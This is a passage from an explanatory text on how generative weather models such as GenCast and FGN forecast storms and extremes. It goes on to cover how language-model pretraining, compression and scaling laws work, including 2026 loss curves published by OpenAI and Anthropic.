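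*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) plots the European ensemble's forecasts for Typhoon Bualoi in 2025. At intermediate forecast ranges, the predicted positions fell into separate clusters, so no average position could represent them.

GraphCast predicts the weather at each grid point, not a storm's position, so it averages the possible outcomes at each point. If a storm is equally likely to take an eastern or a western track, the wind on each track might be 50 metres per second if the storm comes that way and 10 if it doesn't. The best forecast for each track is then 30 metres per second, so the forecast shows two weak storms instead of one strong one.

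In the northern hemisphere, storms turn anticlockwise, so a storm to the west brings the town a wind from the south, and a storm to the east brings a wind from the north. If the wind would blow at 30 metres per second either way, the two directions cancel out and the forecast for the town is calm. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) report in *GenCast* that GraphCast greatly underestimates wind speed when the speed is calculated from the forecast winds in each direction.

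The further ahead the forecast, the more the possible futures differ and the blurrier their average becomes. One day ahead, they are nearly the same, so the average still looks like realistic weather. At ten days, fronts and storms could be in many places, and averaging smooths them away. Lam and colleagues acknowledged this and wrote that modelling uncertainty more explicitly was a crucial next step.

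### Drawing the futures separately

GenCast took that step. Price and colleagues trained it on 40 years of ERA5 data as a diffusion model, the kind used to generate images. Instead of a prompt, it takes the last two weather states, and it generates the weather 12 hours later. Repeating this 30 times makes a 15-day forecast. Starting again with fresh noise gives another possible future, so 50 runs make an ensemble. For the storm near the town, about 25 runs would send it west and 25 east, and each would contain one storm at full strength.

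Price and colleagues illustrate this with Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019. GenCast's individual forecasts were sharp both one day and 15 days ahead. The average of 50 of them was blurry, like GraphCast's single forecast. GenCast's predicted tracks varied widely a week before landfall but fell within a small range by the day before.

GenCast learns the probability of the next weather state given the last two, and it needs real weather to start from. It still counts as generative because it produces complete new weather states rather than a label or an average. Feeding each new state into the next prediction gives a distribution over 15-day sequences, each consistent from one step to the next.

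### Why decisions need probabilities

Suppose that preparing for a storm costs the town $1 million and being hit unprepared costs $100 million. The town should then prepare whenever the probability of a hit is above 1 per cent, by the same reasoning that sets a court's threshold for detention. A single forecast that the storm will miss doesn't help the town decide, even if such forecasts are right 95 times in 100, because the town should still prepare at a 5 per cent risk.

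A larger ensemble is also more likely to include rare events. With 50 forecasts, an event with a probability of 1 per cent is missing from all of them about 60 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605). With 1,000 forecasts, it should appear in about ten.

Price and colleagues measured how much ensemble forecasts from GenCast and ENS would improve decisions about whether to prepare for a storm, compared with relying on past averages alone. When preparing costs a hundredth of the possible loss, GenCast's forecasts were worth 11 per cent more than ENS's one day ahead, 38 per cent more at three days and 106 per cent more at five days.

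### Against the European centre's systems

Squared error would be an unfair way to compare ensembles, because it penalises any forecast that commits itself to one side. Forecasters use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For a single quantity, it is the average distance between the forecasts and what happened, minus half the average distance between pairs of forecasts. Lower is better. For the storm with two equally likely tracks, the expected scores are:

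| Forecast | Squared error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Always the middle | 10,000 | 100 |
| Always east | 20,000 | 100 |
| Random draws, half west and half east | 20,000 for each draw | 50 |

The random draws score 100 − ½ × 100 = 50. Spreading out the forecasts helps only when the future is uncertain. If the storm were certain to go east, the same draws would still score 50, but always forecasting east would score 0.

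The published comparisons count "targets", each a combination of a weather variable, a height and a time ahead:

| AI model | Compared with | Score | Share of targets on which the AI model was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | HRES | Squared error | 90.3% of 1,380 |
| GraphCast, run from varied starting conditions | ENS | CRPS | 27% |
| GenCast | ENS | CRPS | 97.4% of 1,320 |

GraphCast's blurring gives it an advantage in the first row. Lam and colleagues therefore blurred each system's forecasts by the amount that minimised their squared error. GraphCast was still more accurate on 88.0 per cent of targets, which shows that its forecasts contained more information.

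The second row is the most direct test of whether a predictor can replace a generator. Running GraphCast from varied starting conditions produces an ensemble, but each forecast in it is still an average of possible outcomes, and the ensemble was consistently overconfident. GenCast beat it on 99.6 per cent of targets. The two networks differ in design and in the length of their time steps, so the training goal may not account for the whole gap.

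### One pass instead of many

Diffusion is slow because the network has to run many times for every step of the forecast. DeepMind's newer models use a different method, the functional generative network (FGN), introduced in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025).

GenCast begins each step with random noise for the whole globe and refines it into weather. FGN draws only 32 random numbers, which enter every layer and slightly change how the network computes. One set of numbers might produce the western storm and another the eastern one. FGN forecasts the next six hours in a single pass through the network. It is over three times the size of GenCast and takes twice as many steps, but it produces a 15-day forecast eight times faster.

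The random numbers represent chance in the weather. The model itself is also uncertain, since training could have ended with other parameters that fit past weather equally well. Alet and colleagues therefore trained four networks from different random starts and took a quarter of the ensemble from each.

The loss is the CRPS. During training, the network makes two forecasts from independently drawn random numbers, and gradient descent lowers their score at each grid point separately. This loss doesn't directly require the forecasts at different points to fit together. Separate models for each town could all give the right odds of rain, yet together produce maps with rain scattered at random, like the spam filter's fake emails.

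FGN's maps are mostly coherent, and Alet and colleagues speculate that the design is the reason. The output has 87 million numbers but only 32 sources of randomness, each of which affects the whole globe. The network can hardly vary the weather in one town independently of the next, so the easiest way to get every point right may be to learn how the points vary together. The results fit this explanation. FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast on 99.9 per cent of targets, by 6.5 per cent on average. Its lead was larger on regional averages, which depend on how neighbouring points vary together.

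### The 2026 hurricane season

In August, DeepMind published a hurricane version of this model in Nature. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes training data that combined global weather with records of nearly 5,000 historical storms. On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts of both track and strength were about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Its average three-day error was around 100 km in position and 11 knots in wind speed. It now generates 1,000 possible futures for each storm, up from 50 in 2025.

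DeepMind's model predicted hurricane strength with an accuracy that surprised scientists. Strength depends on small-scale processes around the storm's core, so forecasters had relied on special models with very fine grids. DeepMind's model takes in data on a coarser 28 km grid, and Google DeepMind says it is still an open question why this works.

Forecasting a live hurricane season is a harder test than forecasting past storms, because nobody knows the outcome when the forecast comes out. Meteorologist Michael Lowry reports the season's results up to 6 September in WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). In the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, DeepMind's track forecasts were more accurate than the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center, by as much as 30 per cent five days ahead. The two were about equally accurate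 on storm strength, where the best forecasts came from HCCA, a program that blends several models and corrects their known biases.

In early October, Hurricane Isaias made landfall near Destin, Florida. Conventional models had initially pointed to southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, as Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*.

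The human forecasters in these results also used models. The center has used AI models since June 2025, and in 2026 it added DeepMind's to some of the blends its forecasters consult, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In slides covering Hurricane Melissa, which devastated Jamaica in 2025, the center's parent agency, NOAA, rates DeepMind's track forecast as comparable to the official one or slightly better, and well ahead of every other model.

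The official forecast also aims to be steady, which makes it somewhat less accurate. The center changes its forecasts gradually because evacuations are expensive to reverse, while a model's track can swing back and forth every six hours. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, DeepMind had the smallest average error, but that measure doesn't capture steadiness, and its track jumped erratically before settling on a shift to the east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had closed in on the right track sooner.

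### Records and sudden turns

Early evidence suggested that a model that learns from the past might fail when the weather does something new. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, a Chinese model that gives a single forecast, beat physics models on typhoon tracks overall but did worse on rare sudden turns. In 2026, a global test by Zhang and colleagues (not the chess researchers) found that AI models underestimated record-breaking heat more than physics models did.

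Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that such tests mostly compared averages with single possible futures. An average almost never reaches a record, for the same reason that the forecast for the eastern track was 30 metres per second and not 50. They compared ensembles instead, using heat over land in 2022, and counted how many record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the ensemble. The ranges cover different times ahead:

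| Ensemble | Records above every forecast |
|---|---|
| European physics ensemble | 39–45% |
| The same, after statistical correction | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (FGN) | 9–17% |

The third and fourth rows are evidence against the claim that AI models can't forecast anything beyond their training data. The second row shows that, with a correction that takes little computation, the physics ensemble misses about as often as the AI ensembles. But the AI ensembles' probabilities were still clearly more accurate. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the uncorrected physics ensemble by 24 per cent and GenCast by 21 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the corrected physics ensemble. The test covers one year and one kind of extreme.

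The strength of storms is a harder problem. Chalumeau and colleagues found that, for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025, FGN gave the actual positions a higher probability than the European ensemble did. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics ensemble came closer. Part of the cause is that storms in the ERA5 data are too weak, so a network that learned ERA5 perfectly would reproduce that error. The hurricane version of DeepMind's model also learned from storm records, which include observed wind speeds.

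Averaging over time can weaken storms too. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* compared ways of training the centre's own AI model. Training the model on long chains of its own forecasts improved its predictions of storms' tracks but made the storms far too weak. Without that stage, the model kept most of the improvement in tracks and predicted storms' strength about as well as the physics system.

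### What still comes from physics

AI forecasts have not fully replaced the equations. A physics model filled the gaps in ERA5, and GenCast also needs a physics-based system to turn each day's scattered observations into a complete starting state. Lam and colleagues wrote that their approach should not be seen as a replacement for traditional methods. Wessel and colleagues note that the first models to forecast directly from observations are now appearing. They also found that AI models have the same trouble with night-time temperatures as the physics system, but in a weaker form, possibly because of their training data.

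Physics models calculate each future from physical equations, but a network's output only has to resemble past weather. Alet and colleagues found faint honeycomb patterns in some humidity forecasts that matched the network's internal mesh rather than anything in the atmosphere. One of their networks also produced several unstable forecasts, so they discarded it and trained another.

Chalumeau and colleagues tested whether FGN reproduces the link between stronger storms and lower central pressure, which the loss used to train FGN does not directly measure. After allowing for FGN's winds being too weak overall, they found that its winds and pressures varied together as they do in the European centre's data. The model had therefore learned a physical regularity. Whether good prediction amounts to knowing the laws behind such a regularity is a separate question, which an experiment on planetary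 orbits tests more directly.

### Many questions about one subject

Generating whole weather states makes these models more flexible than COMPAS, which needs new labels for every new question. For example, anyone can count how many of GenCast's 50 futures bring frost to a vineyard. Price and colleagues converted GenCast's winds into electricity output at 5,344 wind farms. The resulting regional power forecasts were about 20 per cent better than those from ENS up to two days ahead, although GenCast had never trained on wind power. GraphCast, which gives only one forecast, also predicted storm tracks without special training, so the flexibility comes partly from predicting the whole state of the atmosphere. Generative models also provide the probabilities of different outcomes.

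GenCast learned a distribution over millions of numbers, but it can only answer questions about weather. In the sense that matters for superintelligence, it is as narrow as a spam filter. It can't estimate how many people will ignore an evacuation order, because its data contain nothing about people. It outputs values such as temperature, wind and pressure at fixed points on a grid, so it can't represent a sentence or a move in Go.

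## A language model: how predicting text produces general abilities

Unlike a weather model, a language model outputs text, and people have used text to record chess games, sums, murder mysteries, computer programs and weather forecasts. The single task of learning to continue any text therefore covers nearly every subject people write about. The model is still trained to predict, with the same logarithmic loss as the spam filter, but nobody has to label the data because the text itself shows what came next.

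### From text to probabilities

Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, repeats the same steps on an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code.

First, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. Engineers usually build a tokenizer by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the most common pair of neighbouring pieces. For example, "t" and "h" become "th", then "th" and "e" become "the". After tens of thousands of merges, common words are single tokens, while rare words take several. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o (2024) has about 200,000.

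The network stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and these numbers are parameters. The list for "roses" starts out the same in every text, so the layers of the transformer use a calculation called attention to add information from the words around it.

Take the unfinished sentence "The roses in the vase". The next word should be "are" and not "is", although the nearest noun is singular. From the list at each position, the network computes three shorter lists, called the query, the key and the value. It then multiplies the query at "vase" by the key at "roses", number by number, and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose the score is 3 for "roses", 1 for "vase" itself and 0 for each of the other three words. The network turns the scores into weights:

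weight = e^score / (sum of e^score over all tokens so far).

This gives 0.78 for "roses", 0.11 for "vase" and 0.04 for each of the others. The network averages the values using these weights, so the last position now holds mostly information from "roses", which can include the fact that the word is plural.

The model learns in training that a verb agrees with its subject, without anyone programming the rule. The parameters that produce queries, keys and values start as random numbers, and training adjusts them along with all the others. Each layer runs many attention calculations in parallel, then passes the list of numbers at each position through a small ordinary neural network. A position can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, because otherwise the network could look up the next token instead of predicting it.

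After the last layer, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the same formula turns the scores into probabilities. The network might give "are" a probability of 0.6, "were" 0.2 and "is" 0.05, with the remaining 0.15 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. The loss is then −ln 0.6 = 0.51 if the text continues with "are", and −ln 0.05 = 3.0 if it continues with "is".

Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to each token's score is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is correct. Here that is −0.4 for "are", 0.2 for "were" and 0.05 for "is". The adjustment therefore raises the score of "are" and lowers the others, with the largest reductions for the most likely wrong tokens. The computer works backwards through the layers to calculate how each parameter affected these scores, then changes all the parameters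 slightly. A page of 1,000 tokens provides almost 1,000 such predictions in a single pass.

To write, the program draws a token from the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text is the product

P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂|x₁) × P(x₃|x₁,x₂) × …

The spam filter also multiplied probabilities, but it treated words as independent. In a language model, each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, so the multiplication is exact as long as the text fits into the network's input.

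### A sum, a chess game and a murder

The loss falls whenever the model assigns a higher probability to the correct token. It doesn't measure grammar or arithmetic separately, but learning either can raise that probability, depending on the text.

Consider a page that contains "48 + 37 =" and then "85", which for simplicity is a single token here:

| What the model has learned | Numbers it considers equally likely | Loss |
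|---|---|---|
| A two-digit number comes next | 90 | 4.5 |
| The last digit must be 5, because 8 + 7 = 15 | 9 | 2.2 |
| How to add, with 99% confidence in the answer | – | 0.01 |

Each step towards addition lowers the loss, so gradient descent can learn it gradually. A model could also memorise the sums of two-digit numbers, since there are only 8,100 pairs. There are 810 billion pairs of six-digit numbers, and most never appear in the training data, so a model can predict their sums only by learning a method for adding.

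A chess record such as "1. e4 e5 2. Qh5 Nc6 3. Bc4 Nf6 4." usually continues with "Qxf7#", because White's queen can capture on f7 and give checkmate. A model can memorise this famous trap, but thirty moves into a game the position is nearly always new. There might be 30 legal moves, and a model that gives each the same probability has a loss of ln 30 = 3.4. If it can narrow them to the three sensible ones, its loss falls to 1.1. To identify the legal moves, it has to track the pieces in some form, although the record never shows the board. The transformers that Zhang and colleagues trained on Lichess games learned to play from such records alone.

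Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used the last page of a detective story as an example. The detective gathers the suspects and says "the murderer is", and the next token is a name. A model that gives all six suspects equal probability has a loss of ln 6, or about 1.8. A model that uses the clues to give the right name a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1.

The detective story also shows that the loss has little control over how a model reaches its answer. The first person the police arrest is seldom the murderer, so a model that knows only this convention can rule out one suspect and lower its loss to 1.6 without using any clues. Training favours whatever lowers the loss most easily, which may be a shortcut. But once the model has fully used a shortcut, any further improvement has to come from something else.

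### From Shannon's guessing game to GPT-3

The mathematician Claude Shannon measured how well people predict text in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). One participant guessed a passage letter by letter, learning the correct letter after each guess, and got 89 of 129 characters right. Most of the errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible. From a longer experiment in which people kept guessing until they were right, Shannon estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per letter for a reader who has seen the previous 100, compared with 4.75 bits for random letters and spaces. Readers' knowledge of spelling, grammar and the subject accounts for most of the difference.

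In 2017, OpenAI researchers found that a network trained only to predict text had learned something about what the text meant. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained an older type of network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. When the researchers fixed that unit at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or hostile reviews. A simple classifier using the network's features correctly labelled 91.8 per cent of sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, compared with 90.2 per cent for the best earlier system.

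The unit exists because angry and happy reviews continue differently, so tracking the mood lowers the loss. The ImageNet network learned to detect spots because that also lowered its loss, but it needed labels. Whether a unit for mood forms depends on the training data. Mood affects nearly every sentence of a review, but tracking it wouldn't help a network predict railway timetables.

GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, learned to predict text from 8 million web pages on many subjects. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports that it could attempt tasks nobody had trained it to do. Text prediction had given it a wide range of skills, though most were poor. It answered questions about short passages as well as or better than three of four comparison systems that had learned from more than 127,000 examples. To get a summary,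 the researchers added "TL;DR:" after an article, because people on the internet write this abbreviation before a summary. The summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article.

GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, made the approach practical. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put solved examples of a task into the prompt and left the parameters unchanged. GPT-3 got 76.9 per cent of two-digit additions right with no examples, 99.6 per cent with one and 100 per cent with 50. Web pages are full of lists, tables and exercises in which every line follows the same pattern, so recognising a pattern from a few lines lowers the loss. TabPFN also learns from examples in its input, but only for tables.

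Brown and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the sums. They searched the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions from their test and found 17. GPT-3 answered 80.4 per cent of such additions correctly, so it can't have memorised most of them. It often made mistakes by failing to carry a 1, which is consistent with doing addition. But it had not learned a fully general method, since it got only 9.3 per cent of five-digit additions right.

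### Writing in an author's style

A language model can learn literary style by the same mechanism. An author's habits of vocabulary, rhythm and punctuation make some continuations more probable than others, so a model lowers its loss by identifying the author. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is the best test so far of whether the resulting prose convinces readers.

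Chakrabarty and colleagues asked writers trained in graduate creative-writing programmes to produce passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. They prompted ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to do the same. They also fine-tuned ChatGPT, meaning they trained it further on a smaller body of text, here the complete works of one author at a time. Then 159 readers, some of them experts, compared pairs of passages without knowing who or what had written them.

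The table gives the experts' preferences as odds ratios. A value of 1 means they had no preference, above 1 means they preferred the AI, and below 1 means they preferred the human writers.

| | Faithfulness to the author's style | Quality of the writing |
|---|---|---|
| AI with prompts only | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| AI fine-tuned on the author's works | 8.16 | 1.87 |

Fine-tuning reversed the result. It removed features that mark prose as AI-written, such as a high density of clichés, and the best AI detectors flagged only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned passages, compared with 97 per cent of the prompted ones. The prompted models had also been trained on a great deal of fiction, but prompting doesn't change a model's parameters, so these features remained. Fine-tuning and generating the passages cost a median of $81 per author.

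The model's advantage in style was much larger than its advantage in quality, which suggests that a model can learn an author's style more easily than it can learn to write well. Passages of 450 words also don't test whether it can plot a novel or keep a character consistent for 300 pages. In these short passages, though, expert readers judged the model's imitations better than those of trained human writers, which is stronger evidence than the similarity scores researchers have used for pictures.

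### Why predicting is compressing

Shannon noticed that a record of someone's guesses can replace the text. Suppose the guesser has an identical twin who would always make the same guesses. The twin could recover the passage exactly from the number of guesses each letter took, and most of these numbers would be 1.

Two computers running the same language model are such twins. Suppose that at some point in a text the model gives "the" a probability of 1/2, "a" 1/4, "my" 1/8 and "your" 1/8. The sender can write "the" as 0, "a" as 10, "my" as 110 and "your" as 111. The receiver runs the model too, gets the same probabilities and therefore knows the code. These codes are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits long, and in general a token with probability p costs

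−log₂ p bits.

On average, this code takes 1.75 bits per token, while a code that ignored the probabilities would take 2. Most probabilities aren't neat fractions like these, but arithmetic coding encodes the whole text as one long number and gets within a couple of bits of the ideal total.

The training loss is the average of −ln p, which measures compressed length in units that convert to bits when divided by 0.693. Lowering the loss by a tenth therefore shortens the compressed file by a tenth. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats "compressor" and "predictor" as two names for the same thing.

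In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) compared how well text is compressed by two ordinary compression programs, gzip and zstd, and by three sizes of the open language model Qwen3. The results are in bits per byte, and uncompressed text takes 8.

| | News articles from 2026 | Papal encyclical from May 2026 | *Finnegans Wake* |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 3.03 | 2.74 | 3.68 |
| zstd | 2.47 | 2.38 | 3.25 |
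| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.66 | 0.61 | 1.96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.87 |

The news articles and the encyclical came out a year after the models did, so the models can't have memorised them. Ordinary compression programs shorten text mainly by exploiting repeated strings, while a language model also uses grammar and facts. James Joyce's novel, written largely in invented words, takes about three times as many bits as the news.

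These figures leave out the size of the model. A program that contained the whole text could "compress" it to nothing, so a fair measure has to include everything the receiver needs to reconstruct the text. Qwen3-14B has 14 billion parameters, which take up 14 GB at one byte each. The news sample is 1 MB, so including the parameters raises the compressed size from 0.60 to 112,001 bits per byte of text.

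Even the smallest model takes up 4.8 billion bits, but it saves 1.67 bits per byte of text compared with zstd, so it needs 2.88 GB of similar text to make up for its size. By the same calculation, Qwen3-14B needs about 60 GB.

The sender can also avoid sending the parameters. The sender and the receiver start with the same untrained network, whose random parameters both can generate from one short number. The sender encodes the first batch of text with this network, which predicts badly, so the batch takes many bits. Both then train their copies on that batch in the same way, so the copies stay identical, and use the improved network for the next batch. As Greene explains, the total length of the message is the sum of all the losses during training, plus the length of a short program, however many parameters the network has.

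Suppose a network trains on four batches of a million tokens each, and encoding them with its predictions takes 10, 6, 4 and 3 bits per token. The whole text then takes 23 million bits. At the final rate of 3 bits per token it would have taken 12 million, so the other 11 million were needed because the network was still learning. Memorising a passage doesn't help the network predict it, because the network has to predict each passage before training on it. The total is short only if what the network learned from earlier text helps with later text. So a huge model that achieves a short total has done more than store its data, at least if it trained on each passage once.

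A model that compresses text well can also compress other kinds of data. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) reports that Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained mainly on text, compressed small pieces of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their original size, compared with 58.5 per cent for the image format PNG. These figures leave out the size of Chinchilla itself, which would have far outweighed the saving. Still, something Chinchilla learned from text helped it predict the next pixels in a row. Some theorists go further and hold that compression and intelligence are the same thing.

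### Forecasting the loss

Engineers can estimate a model's loss before they train it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

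The first term, E, is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. It corresponds to the irreducible error in forecasts of people's lives. Many sentences can continue in several sensible ways, and no model can reliably predict which one the writer chose. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters to represent the patterns in text, and the third is the extra loss from training on too little text to learn those patterns.

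DeepMind used the formula to show that the language models of the time were too large for the amount of text they learned from. Its earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens of text. Its newer model, Chinchilla, had a quarter as many parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, but took about as much computation to train.

| | E | Too few parameters | Too little text | Predicted loss |
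|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla also did better than Gopher on most tests of knowledge and reasoning.

Each further improvement takes more text and computation than the last. Halving the third term takes about 12 times as much text. Using ten times as much computation as Chinchilla, with the increase split evenly between parameters and text, would lower the loss by 0.07, and another tenfold increase would lower it by only 0.05.

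The value of E is uncertain because nobody can train an unlimited model, so it has to be extrapolated. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted the formula to data recovered from the original charts and got 1.82 rather than 1.69. The value also applies to only one collection of text and one tokenizer. Computer code is more predictable than most prose, so a loss well below 1.69 on code doesn't contradict the formula.

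### OpenAI's record from GPT-3.5 to 2026

Companies rarely publish the losses of their best models. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released losses for models going back to GPT-3.5, partly so that companies could use them to agree on limits to development. The losses are for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. They were measured on code from OpenAI's own programs, which was not in the models' training data.

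Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that log-perplexity is another name for the logarithmic loss, so the typical probability of the correct token is e^(−loss). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the losses in the first column, and the next two columns follow from them:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Bits per token | What it corresponds to |
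|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 1.43 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 0.40 | 1.31 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 0.47 | 1.10 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.98–1.01 | The range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities |

"Typical" here means the geometric mean, which low probabilities pull down more than they do an ordinary average. The ordinary average of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.5, but their geometric mean is 0.3.

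The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so even a rise from 0.40 to 0.47 per token makes a large difference over a longer passage. For 100 tokens of average difficulty, the model at 0.76 gives the programmer's actual text a probability about 3 million times as high as GPT-4 does (e^(0.15 × 100) = 3.3 million).

The fall sped up in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the published figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model, and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. The ratio depends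 on how the lines are fitted, and METR puts it at roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

According to the scaling formula, the loss should fall more and more slowly if a company multiplies its model's parameters and training text by the same factor every year. The improvement could accelerate only if computation grew much faster, or if better methods and data changed the constants in the formula.

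The loss may have fallen quickly partly because OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the online forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The figures fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A fast fall after a long standstill may be a one-off, and less than a year of data is too little to tell.

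The philosopher Toby Ord has a more basic worry, that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but points out that OpenAI itself describes the amount of test data as small. He also mentions a concern about the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can distort the loss per token. Suppose one tokenizer splits a word into two tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, and another keeps it as one token with a probability of 0.25. The word's total loss is 2 bits in both cases, but the loss per token is 1 bit with the first tokenizer and 2 bits with the second. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, a switch to longer tokens could have hidden real progress and made the curve before 2026 look too flat. Greene's unit, bits per byte, avoids the problem.

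A single codebase is also a narrow sample. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark that measures loss separately on 546 kinds of English text and code, because a model that predicts one kind well may not predict another as well. Adding more code to the training data will lower a model's loss on code, but perhaps not on history or law.

### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's losses in response. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, with a large drop at the November model. Anthropic and OpenAI used different test data, so readers can compare the shapes of their curves but not the numbers directly. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems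 to have fallen faster in 2026. METR finds the change less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

A second company found something similar with other data, so the acceleration is less likely to be purely an artefact of OpenAI's test. This finding also supports gw's account of why OpenAI's curve bends so sharply. Size is probably not the whole cause. 机器之心's report quotes Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, in many cases far fewer, and that people tend to overestimate this number.

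Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main drawback is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining. Techkoll quotes Kaplan as observing that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved Anthropic's models but barely changed their loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarises Anthropic's argument that a limit on loss would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

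### Which abilities appear at which loss

The scaling formula predicts a model's loss, but the loss is a poor guide to what companies and users care about, which is what the model can do. One reason is that the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a certain kind of reasoning, and the probability a model gives the correct token in those cases rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The model now usually gets these tokens right instead of wrong, but its average loss has fallen by only about 0.0002, too little to notice on a chart.

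Many tasks also require a long series of correct steps. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.8, it solves 11 per cent of problems. At 0.9 it solves 35 per cent, and at 0.99 it solves 90 per cent. A smooth improvement in each step can therefore look like the sudden appearance of a new ability. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was, instead of simply right or wrong, and most of the apparent jump with size disappeared. Predicting when an ability will appear would still require knowing beforehand how many steps the task takes and how reliable each one will be at a given loss.

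Forecasts can work for skills that smaller models already have to some degree. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of simple programming problems. In another test, models had to judge whether a bet had been wise, regardless of its outcome. Accuracy on this test had been falling as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

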